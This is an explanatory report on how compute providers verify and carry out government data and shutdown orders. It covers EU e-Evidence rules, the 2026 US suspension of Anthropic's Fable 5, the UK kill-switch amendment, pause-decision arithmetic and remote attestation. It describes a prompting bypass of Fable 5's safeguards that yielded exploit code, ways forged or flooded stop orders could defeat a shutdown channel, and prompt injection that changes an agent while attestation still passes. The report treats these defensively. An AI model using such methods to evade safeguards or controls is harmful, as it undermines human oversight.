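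### A channel built in law

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, is meant to make government orders easier to authenticate. Since 18 August 2026, it has let a judge or prosecutor in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, without first asking the authorities there. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, the EU's official summary, lists storage and processing services among those the regulation covers, wherever the data are.

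American compute providers can be subject to the EU's e-Evidence rules without having an office or a server in Europe. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) explains that a provider is covered if it has a significant number of users in a member state or aims marketing at one, but not merely because Europeans can open its website. Every covered provider must name a recipient for orders, either its EU establishment or, if it has none, a legal representative it appoints. The recipient and the provider are both liable if they ignore an order.

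The text of the Regulation, as the Council of the EU published it, sets out how an order for data should travel:

1. The issuing authority fills in a European Production Order Certificate (EPOC). The certificate names the authority, the recipient, the account, the type of data and the criminal law that applies. In an emergency it also gives the reasons for the urgency.
2. The authority signs the certificate with a qualified electronic signature or seal, which is a digital signature that meets EU standards for identifying the signer.
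3. It sends the certificate through a "decentralised IT system" that connects the member states' own systems. The recipient uses the same system to reply.
4. The recipient preserves the data immediately and sends them within ten days. In an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure, it has eight hours.

An authority that only wants to prevent deletion can send a preservation order instead. The provider then keeps the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30.

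The safeguards depend on what the authority wants:

| | Subscriber details, or data needed only to identify a user | Other traffic data, and the content of files and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve the order | A judge, court or public prosecutor | A judge or court |
| Which crimes | Any | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and certain others such as attacks on computer systems |
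| Does the recipient's country get a copy? | No | Yes, unless the crime and the person's home are both in the issuing country |
| Can police send it before approval in an emergency? | Yes, if they seek approval within 48 hours | No |

An EPOC for stored files is therefore invalid if only a prosecutor has approved it, even if its signature is valid. The authority in the recipient's country has ten days to refuse an order copied to it, for example because the data are legally privileged or the conduct is not a crime there. In an emergency it has 96 hours, but the provider has already sent the data by then. If the authority refuses, the issuing authority must delete the data or restrict their use, but its investigators may already have read them.

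A compute provider should first check whether the order should have gone to its customer instead. The Regulation directs orders to the "controller", the company that decides why and how to process the personal data. An authority can send an order to the compute provider only if it cannot identify the controller or if contacting the controller might harm the investigation. The certificate must confirm that one of these conditions is met.

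A provider that finds an order incomplete or plainly wrong can ask for clarification. The authority has five days to reply, and the duty to hand over data is suspended until it does. If the provider refuses the order, the issuing authority can ask the recipient's country to enforce it. The provider can then object, for instance because the wrong authority issued the order or because the provider does not hold the data. But *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* (Loksa, 2026) notes that providers generally have no independent remedy against the order itself. Fines can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

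The Regulation protects a provider from claims by users if it complied in good faith with an EPOC, but it does not specify whether a convincing forgery counts as one. The emergency procedure for subscriber details also has the weakness that helped forgers in the United States. Police may seek approval up to 48 hours after issuing the order, but the provider must answer within eight, so it could hand over the data 40 hours before anyone independent has reviewed the request. In that case, the provider relies on the signature and the IT system to check that the order is real.

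### How far the system works in practice

Many countries were not ready when the Regulation began to apply. The Commission had already sent formal notices to 22 member states in March 2026 because they had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive, according to Emerging Europe's *The EU's E-Evidence framework* (2026). Ireland was one of them, although many large technology companies are registering their recipients there, according to *Нови европейски правила регламентират как ще се събират дигитални доказателства*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. Portugal published its law two days after the start date and gave providers six months to appoint a recipient, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026).

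The IT system was late too. In June, EuroISPA's *e-Evidence Regulation* (2026), a position paper from an association of internet providers, stated that the system was still under development and that companies needed at least 18 months to connect to it once the specifications were confirmed. The association was asking for a grace period and had an interest in stressing the delays. But the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported, in *България не може да търси от Google и Meta спешна помощ*, that only ten countries were fully ready the day after the Regulation took effect.

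When the system does not work, authorities may send orders by other means that let the recipient confirm they are genuine. Judge-Raza expects temporary channels and warns that gaps in the system do not postpone the provider's duties. During the rollout, a provider may therefore receive a genuine order by email with an eight-hour deadline, and a forged order would look the same. The provider should still insist on a qualified signature and call the authority back.

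A provider can also check whether the supposed sender has the power to issue orders. Each member state must tell the Commission which authorities are competent to do so, and the Commission publishes this information. According to 24 Chasa, Bulgaria had not designated any authorities when the Regulation took effect, so a provider that received an order from a "Bulgarian prosecutor" that week would have had good reason to reject it.

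The system may not suit the largest files. In a November talk for network operators, *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*, Handsche (2026) warned of a "hard size limit" on what the system can carry. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. If an authority lawfully ordered a copy, the provider would probably have to deliver it another way, and would need to verify the destination as carefully as it verified the order.

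Official statistics will eventually show how many orders authorities issue, how many providers fulfil and how long providers take to fulfil them. The Regulation does not require anyone to count forged orders, so the statistics may not show whether the system stops them.

### A German order and an American one

Suppose Alder, an American compute provider with a legal representative in Dublin, rents chips to a reseller. A judge in Hamburg is investigating a computer fraud that carries a maximum sentence of five years. She wants the files and messages in one account but cannot find out who controls it, because the account is in the reseller's name. She sends an EPOC to Alder's representative, with a copy to the Irish authority.

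On day 1, Alder verifies the signature and finds the court on the Commission's list. The offence is serious enough to permit an order for content, and the certificate gives the reason for sending the order to Alder instead of the controller. Alder preserves the data. The judge has not asked for secrecy, so Alder informs the reseller, which tells its customer, a Californian developer called Teal.

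On day 4, Teal persuades a US court to order Alder not to release the messages and files. The court relies on the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars American providers from giving the content of communications to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States permitting it. In this example, Germany has no such agreement.

**Day 8.** Alder sends the judge and the Irish authority a "reasoned objection", attaching the American order and explaining the law behind it. Alder has ten days from receiving the EPOC to do this. The objection cannot rely solely on the files being in Texas, or on the absence of a similar kind of order in American law.

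The judge can now withdraw or change her order. If she wants to uphold it, she must ask the competent German court for a review, and Alder does not have to hand over the data until the court decides. The court first determines whether American law forbids the disclosure. If it does, the court weighs several factors, including the interests that law protects, how closely the case is connected to each country, the seriousness of the crime, and the penalties Alder would face for complying.

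The German court can still uphold the order. Alder would then have to disobey either the order or the American court. If it disobeyed the order, it could face a European fine of up to $100 million, based on its worldwide turnover of $5 billion, while disobeying the American court could put it in contempt.

Alder should therefore propose a compromise during the review. It could offer the account's subscriber details, if the American order allows this, and suggest that Germany request the content through the US authorities. This route is slower, but Alder preserved the files on the first day, so they are safe in the meantime.

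The procedure works because a court can suspend the handover of data without losing the evidence. The procedure does not cover orders about computation. If one government told Alder to stop a run and another told it to keep the run going, any delay would favour the second government, and Alder could not ask a court for a review under the Regulation.

### Should all orders come through one channel?

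A single official channel would make it much easier to tell whether an order is genuine. If each of the 18,000 US police organisations had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a mailbox, an average of 18 would lose one each year. A provider that trusted email from all of them would almost certainly trust some criminals. A common system of verified accounts and signatures would stop outsiders from posing as police with a look-alike domain. TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech* reports that some companies already use something similar, relying on portals that vet the people who request data.

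Staff may stop questioning anything that arrives through the portal. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that criminals were advertising access to stolen and fraudulently opened accounts on Kodex, one such portal. In March 2026, a hacker claimed to have copied more than 8 million confidential police tips from an American company through a single customer's account, according to Reuters' *Hacker Says They Compromised Millions of Confidential Police Tips* (2026). Reuters could not verify the claim, and the platform collected tips rather than carrying orders, but the case illustrates how one compromised account can expose a system that many agencies share. Schneier on Security's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* argues more broadly that criminals will use any special access that exists for the police.

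An attacker who steals one officer's account can pose as that officer until someone cancels it. An attacker who can create accounts or signing keys can do more damage, because he can pose as any authority to every provider at once. This second kind of break-in may be far rarer than a stolen mailbox, but each forged order would pass every automatic check.

The European design partly limits this risk. The signature is separate from the system that carries the message, so someone who breaks into that system alone cannot sign as a judge. For most content, the authority in the recipient's country also receives a copy and might notice a false order. But a forger with a stolen signing key could avoid that second check by stating that both the crime and the suspect were in the issuing country.

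On balance, a common channel is worth having, as long as it is only the first check. For orders the provider cannot undo, such as releasing weights or customer records, staff should still call the authority on a number obtained outside the channel. If that call catches nine in ten forged orders, it will still stop nine in ten from an attacker who has taken over the whole channel. The provider also needs another way to learn that the channel is compromised, because an attacker who controls it can block warnings sent through it.

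## Carrying out an urgent order to stop

A provider that receives an order for data can preserve the files and then take days to verify the order. An order to stop a computation leaves less time, because the harm that worries the sender may continue while staff call to verify it. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, mentioned in the first section, was an order to stop. It affected compute providers too, because customers also reached the two models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

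### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials.

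At about 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the White House phoned Anthropic and demanded that it disable the models within roughly 90 minutes, according to press reports summarised in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The formal letter came at 5:21 pm. If the reports are right, the deadline passed nearly three hours before Anthropic had anything in writing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter but does not mention a 90-minute deadline.

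Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carries a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but gave no reason for the restriction.

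Anthropic said publicly that the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees, but that is not quite what Lutnick wrote. Read literally, his letter also covered an American using Fable 5 from Paris, because France is a destination. US export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a company that sorted its users by passport would have cut off some permanent residents unnecessarily.

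The letter was an "is informed" letter, the company-specific notice described in the previous section. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

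Mayer Brown considers this use of the law unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, which goes further than the November rule on chips, under which BIS regulates the supply of physical goods. It also used a provision tied to particular countries to require a licence worldwide.

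### A genuine order that Anthropic disputed and could not follow exactly

Nobody disputed that the order was genuine. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. But the government had not published it, so most people knew its scope and reasons only second-hand, as Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) noted three days later. A reseller that received a supposed copy that weekend would have had no official text to compare it with.

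Anthropic disputed the justification. It complained that the letter lacked detail, and later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Hoefer mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this account comes from a single source and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

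There was also no agreed measure of how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could find it.

Staff who have to act within the hour cannot settle a dispute like this, and they don't need to, because a company can obey an order while somebody else contests it. In this case, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

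Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If it had screened ten million foreign users with a check that caught 99 per cent of them, it would still have served 100,000 people without a licence, under a letter that threatened criminal penalties. Many requests also came from programs rather than people. National Law Review advised companies to look for internal tools, alternative model names and fallback settings that might still send requests to a barred model.

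Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government took a more practical approach when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could apply the list because it knew which organisations its customers were, even though it did not know each user's nationality. A provider that already has verified customer records can offer a government such a list on the first day.

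### What the hosts did, and how Fable 5 returned

The letter named only Anthropic. But Anthropic's promise on 30 June to "re-enable access" on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services shows that Fable 5 had become unavailable there too. Anthropic did not say in either of its posts whether it had disabled the model on those services itself or had asked the hosts to do so.

If the developer controls access, a host only has to make sure the model has stopped and tell its customers. If the host controls access, it has to check the developer's request as it would any other customer's order. A news report that the government has banned a model is a good reason to phone the developer, but it is not an instruction to the host.

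David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, soon said the hope was that Anthropic would fix the safety problem, the government would lift the control, and Fable 5 would return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). But Lutnick's letter set no end date, and Anthropic had to work out the terms of the model's return with officials while its customers waited. The letter of 26 June did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

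The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99 per cent of cases, at the price of blocking more harmless coding requests. The commitments were:

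- to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The cloud hosts were still restoring access, and Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted American organisations, The Tech Portal reported.

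### The UK's proposed "kill switch"

On 16 June, while both models were still offline, the House of Commons debated the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 as a warning about Britain's dependence on American cloud companies. The debate record also includes new clause 12, which would have given the British government its own power to stop AI systems (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

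Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed NC12. Two weeks earlier, he had argued that data centres were part of Britain's critical infrastructure but that the country lacked "the sovereign capability to pull the plug" in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

The text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Under regulations made with this clause, the Secretary of State could direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

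1. there is a security or operational compromise in an important network or information system;
2. an AI system deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it; and
3. the compromise creates a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown. They would also have to maintain secure channels for the minister's directions and regularly practise receiving and following them. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence. Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to report it to Parliament with reasons and try to arrange a debate. A data centre could resume only after it had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent another.

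NC12 required a channel set up in advance, public reasons and conditions for restarting. These requirements dealt with several problems that Anthropic had just experienced, but NC12 had gaps of its own.

The clause defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. A model still in training would usually fall outside that definition. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, head of Control AI, a campaign group that backed the clause, said it would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. Under the published wording, the minister could have stopped such a project only after the system was in use and had contributed to a compromise.

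The right to go to the High Court was also limited to cases where the government stepped in to enforce the rules, for example by closing premises or turning off systems itself. The court could then cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original direction would have had no such right under the clause. It could have sought ordinary judicial review, but compensation is much harder to get that way.

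The clause also left "shutdown" undefined and put no time limit on a direction. An operator would not have known whether to save its customers' work first, or how long to keep the machines off. The regulations could have settled both points.

NC12 had the support of 11 other MPs, but the government had not endorsed it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three proposals that the Commons voted on that day. The Commons rejected all three, and NC12 is not on the list. The Bill went to the House of Lords on 17 June without it, as MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported.

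Part 4 of the Bill already allows directions for national security purposes, but NC12 would have made the power to shut down a data centre explicit. In committee, the shadow minister Ben Spencer had pressed the government on whether Parliament could scrutinise those directions, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. NC12's seven-day report would have allowed that scrutiny for shutdowns.

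### When to act before the checks are complete

Suppose a provider receives an urgent stop order that will take some time to check. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, meaning that the named sender sent it and has the authority to give it. Let C_false be the harm from obeying a false order, and C_missed the harm from waiting when the order is genuine.

Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting at once is therefore better when

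p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed).

Assume that Larch is training a model on 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A false order that leaves them idle for ten hours costs $0.2 million. Assume also that a false deletion of the model and its backups would cost $500 million, and that missing a true order would cost $50 million. The thresholds are:

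- for a pause, 0.2 ÷ 50.2 ≈ 0.4 per cent
- for a deletion, 500 ÷ 550 ≈ 91 per cent

On these figures the provider should pause the run even if it thinks the order is 99 per cent likely to be false.

The 91 per cent threshold makes deletion look safer than it is, because it is based on comparing deletion with doing nothing. If the provider pauses first, deletion prevents only the harm that could still happen during the checks, such as a thief copying the model from storage. If that remaining harm is $1 million, the threshold rises to 500 ÷ 501, or 99.8 per cent. Urgency therefore almost never justifies deleting a model before the checks are complete.

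A pause can also be expensive. If hospitals rely on Larch's finished model and a false pause would cost $20 million, the threshold is 20 ÷ 70, or 29 per cent. A provider therefore needs to know, before an order arrives, which of its customers' jobs serve outside users.

Quicker checks reduce the loss from either mistake without changing the threshold. Suppose staff can reach the sender in 12 minutes instead of ten hours, and that both losses grow in proportion to the delay. The idle chips then cost $4,000, and waiting on a true order does $1 million of harm. Both figures are 50 times smaller than before, so the threshold is still 0.4 per cent.

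The rule has limits even when the arithmetic is right. Nobody on duty at night can tell a 0.2 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance, so the provider should decide in advance which kinds of message lead to an immediate pause. Larch pays for a false pause, but strangers may suffer the harm from a missed stop, so a provider that counts only its own losses and its customers' complaints will wait too long. The contract should protect the provider from claims over a pause that follows the agreed procedure. After the pause, somebody still has to establish whether a government has the legal authority to keep the run stopped, because the rule doesn't settle that.

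### Cheap pauses invite false orders

A provider that pauses for almost any message is easy to sabotage. If a competitor sent one convincing email a day and each caused a ten-hour pause, Larch would have only 14 working hours out of 24. A training run planned for 90 days would then take about 154 days. The idle chips would cost $0.2 million a day, so after 250 days the false pauses would have cost as much as one missed stop.

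The false orders also make true ones less believable. If a channel has carried 300 false orders and one true one, the next order has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being true. That is below the threshold, so under the rule the provider should now ignore it. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the channel with false orders before doing something a real authority would want to stop.

The remedy is to make orders that cause an immediate pause hard to send. A provider could respond according to what it already has from the sender:

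| What the provider has | What it may do at once |
|---|---|
| An email or call from an unregistered sender | Call the named office back on an independent number; look for signs of the reported danger |
| A fresh, valid signature from a registered sender | Save and pause the named run; block outgoing traffic; call back |
| The signature and a successful call back | Keep the run stopped for the period in the order |
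| The same, plus approval by a quorum and confirmed legal authority if a government is asking | Delete data, if the order requires it |

The first row would apply to a call like the one Anthropic reportedly received from the White House. The caller might be genuine, but anyone can make such a call, and forgers commonly set very short deadlines. If staff can see the danger themselves, such as a cluster attacking outside computers, they can pause the cluster on that evidence without waiting to find out who called.

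An attacker must steal a key to reach the second row. The provider cancels that key after one false order, so the attacker has to steal another to continue. A second registered sender should be able to order a pause while the first has no valid key. Otherwise, the attacker could use a false order to stop the one person likely to notice him from sending a real one.

### A procedure for stopping

Suppose a regulator orders Alder, the provider from the previous section, to stop one of Larch's runs. The procedure for stopping it begins long before the order arrives.

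1. Alder registers the regulator's public key, the officials who may use it, the orders they may give and two telephone numbers that someone always answers. It does the same for Larch. It also practises with both of them at least twice a year, measuring how long a pause takes and whether the run restarts properly. Practice orders carry the word "exercise" inside the signed text, so nobody can pass off a real order as a drill by changing the label.

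2. At 14:00 the regulator orders Alder to save and pause run 118 on cluster 7. The order gives the legal basis, a nonce and an end time of 18:00, and the signature covers all of it. An order to "stop Larch" would be too vague. Alder would pause the jobs it could plausibly mean, leave alone any that outside users depend on, and ask.

3. At 14:02 Alder saves the run, pauses it and blocks outgoing traffic from its machines and storage. It keeps the machines and their logs as they are. If the model itself seems to be attacking something, Alder cuts the network first and saves afterwards, because saving a large run can take several minutes.

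4. At 14:05 one employee calls the regulator on a registered number and reads the order back, while another tells Larch. Larch may know something that changes the decision, such as a hospital that has just begun to use the model. If the law forbids Alder to tell Larch, the employee asks the regulator about outside users instead.

5. If the regulator denies having sent the order, Alder cancels the key and prepares to restart. If nobody answers, Alder keeps trying other contacts, and a duty manager decides every 30 minutes whether to continue the pause. The manager's decision gets harder as the cost of the pause grows.

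6. At 18:00 the order expires unless the regulator renews it with a new signed message and a reason. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so no date ever forced the government to look at the restriction again.

When the order expires, Alder no longer has a duty to keep the run stopped, but the machines should not restart automatically. Otherwise, an attacker who wanted a dangerous run to continue could block the order's renewal.

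### Restarting

A false order to restart can do more damage than a false order to stop. An intruder may have altered the run before the pause, or the regulator may have stopped it for a good reason that still applies. Alder should therefore require a separate authorisation to restart, signed with a key that cannot order a stop. Someone who steals the regulator's stopping key can then interrupt a run but not resume one.

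If a confirmed order is still in force, the regulator has to release the run before it can restart, and staff call back to check the release as they checked the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick himself confirmed the change when the US government released Fable 5. If the order has expired or proved false, Larch's authorised contacts can ask for the restart, and a second manager at Alder approves it.

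The regulator should state the conditions for release as early as it can, preferably in the order itself. For example, it could write "Restart when Larch has replaced the stolen key and Alder has confirmed it," so that everyone knows what must be done. NC12's requirement for an incident report and preventive measures would be a reasonable minimum after a serious incident, but excessive after a false order that caused a 12-minute pause.

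Alder can then bring the run back in stages, as Anthropic did with its models. It might start with 100 chips and no outside connections, compare the results with those from before the pause, and add the remaining chips over the next hour. Alder also has to confirm that the machines are running the software Larch approved. An intruder who altered that software may also have altered the program that reports on it, so Alder needs evidence that does not depend on the machines' ordinary software.

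## Checking the machine: remote attestation and location

Before restarting Larch's run, Alder can use remote attestation to find out whether an intruder has changed the machines' software. A protected part of the hardware records which software has started and signs the record, which someone elsewhere can then check. The same signatures can help show where a chip is, so US lawmakers and the chipmaker Nvidia now want to use them against smuggling.

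### Who does what in an attestation

The IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Suppose Larch stores its encrypted model weights with Alder and wants to release the decryption key only to machines running software Larch has approved.

| Role | Job | In this example |
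|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | One of Alder's servers |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key | The company that made the chip |
| Reference value provider | States what the evidence should contain | The chipmaker for the chip's built-in software, Larch for its own programs |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values | A service that Larch trusts |
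| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | Larch's key server, which holds the decryption key |

The key server could check the evidence itself, but evidence from a modern server is complicated. A 2026 draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do this. The draft proposes a common format for reference values, which would make it easier for one verifier to handle chips from several makers.

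### One exchange, step by step

The record begins when the machine starts. Before each program runs, the program before it computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware keeps a running total R, which it updates as

R_new = H(R_old, fingerprint of the next program),

where H is a function that turns any data into a short code and that nobody knows how to run backwards. Software can add to R but cannot set it to a chosen value. A malicious program therefore cannot erase its own entry, because the hardware recorded the entry before the program ran. The very first program has nothing before it to check it, so the maker fixes it in the chip.

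The exchange then goes like this:

1. Larch's key server sends the machine a nonce.
2. The protected part of the machine creates a new pair of keys for this exchange and keeps the private one.
3. The hardware signs the nonce, the recorded measurements and the new public key. It uses a private key that belongs to that chip alone and that ordinary software cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, then the chain of certificates behind it. The maker's signature on the chip's certificate vouches for the chip's key, and a root key that the verifier already holds vouches for the maker's.
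5. The verifier consults the revocation list, where the maker publishes certificates it has cancelled, for example because someone extracted a chip's key.
6. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one from step 1 and that the measurements match the reference values.
7. Larch's key server encrypts the decryption key with the machine's new public key and sends it.

The nonce stops an intruder from replaying a report that the machine signed before he altered the machine. The new public key in the report stops him from passing along a genuine report from an untouched machine and collecting the decryption key himself, because only the machine that signed the report can open what Larch sends.

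A mismatch in step 6 can result from a routine update as well as from an attack. If Alder updates a driver on Sunday night and nobody adds the new version to the reference values, every machine fails the check on Monday morning. Larch's staff may then be tempted to switch it off, as with signatures that keep failing for harmless reasons. Alder should send its planned updates to Larch in advance, so that both the old and new versions count as valid during the update.

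### Protected execution on AI chips

A protected execution environment is part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the operator's administrators cannot read the data or change the programs inside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create such environments on a server's main processor. Nvidia's version, which it calls confidential computing, extends the protection to AI chips. Larch needs evidence from both kinds of processor, because if it checked only the AI chip, altered software on the main processor could copy the weights before they reached the chip.

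Nvidia also uses this technology in Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data centres. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server collects measurements from the AI chips, and the system signs them using certificates on the chips. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts it, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the operator asks.

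Nvidia endorses the keys, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier. Anyone who accepts the result has to trust Nvidia in all three roles, and a break-in at Nvidia could produce false passes for every customer at once. The check covers only the chip's authenticity and configuration, so a pass does not show which model the chip is training.

Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but a data centre with 10,000 H100s could join the service and still have no signed evidence from any of them.

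### What customers, providers and regulators can check

In the example of Larch's decryption key, a customer checks a provider. A provider can also check which system sent it a command. Alder could refuse to release weights unless the order came from a server at Larch that attests to running Larch's approval software. A thief who copied an administrator's password could still log in from his own laptop, but the laptop would fail the check.

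This works less well for AI agents. Alder can confirm that an agent is the version Larch registered, with the limits Larch set. But if the agent reads a web page containing planted instructions, those instructions change what the agent does but not the software that the hardware measured, so the agent still passes.

A regulator might use attestation to check a claim about a workload. Suppose Larch claims that its model refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The regulator writes a test program, and Larch inspects it to make sure it does not leak the weights. A protected machine loads the program, the weights and the regulator's secret questions, runs the test, and signs a report containing the score and the fingerprints of all three. This keeps the weights hidden from the regulator and the questions hidden from Larch. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025)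 covers the two parts of such a scheme as "mutual verification of hardware and code" and "verifiable confidential computing".

Fingerprinting the weights adds little time. If they take up one terabyte and the machine can process two gigabytes a second, fingerprinting takes 500 seconds, which would lengthen a five-hour test by less than 3 per cent. Encrypting the data that moves between processors also adds time, but the amount depends on how much data moves, so Larch would have to measure it on its own model.

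The score applies only to the weights the machine tested. Larch could pass the test with one model and offer the public another, so the machines that serve the public would have to attest to the same fingerprint.

It is harder for Larch to prove that it did not do something. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and wants to show that it is not secretly training a very large model. If 9,000 chips attest to harmless work, the other 1,000 could be doing anything. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, those 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The regulator can therefore calculate an upper limit on the computation Larch could hide, as long as it knows how many chips Larch has.

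### What a passing report leaves open

Attestation shows which hardware and code answered. If an intruder types an order into the approved software on an unlocked computer in Larch's office, every measurement will still match. An unlawful demand from a ministry could also come from a server that passes attestation. The approved code may also be unsafe, because a reference value identifies a version but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. When someone finds a serious flaw, the verifier has to stop accepting that version's value.

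Researchers with physical access to servers have also defeated protected execution schemes that are in commercial use. Intel and AMD have replied that they did not design the products to resist such attacks. That limit is reasonable when the threat is a remote hacker, but it is less comforting for Larch, because Alder's technicians have physical access every day and a smuggler who owns a chip can spend as long as he likes attacking it. Larch still needs locked racks, cameras and a provider it has reason to trust.

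### Measuring distance by delay

An internet address doesn't reliably show where a chip is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, whose shipment to China is subject to strict US licensing, at internet addresses that location databases place in China. Lava cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). A smuggler could use the same method to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

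The time a reply takes is harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which researchers have demonstrated with H100s. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to go there and back, so a reply after t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

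200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t km

from the server. A round trip of 12 ms puts it within 1,200 km.

The operator can hold back the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A proxy doesn't help the smuggler, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

A radio signal through air travels faster than a signal through fibre, covering about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker assumes that speed when the opponent is well funded. The table applies both speeds to a landmark server in Singapore, which is a little over 1,900 km from the nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan.

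| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest, by radio | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a radio link for much of the way |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

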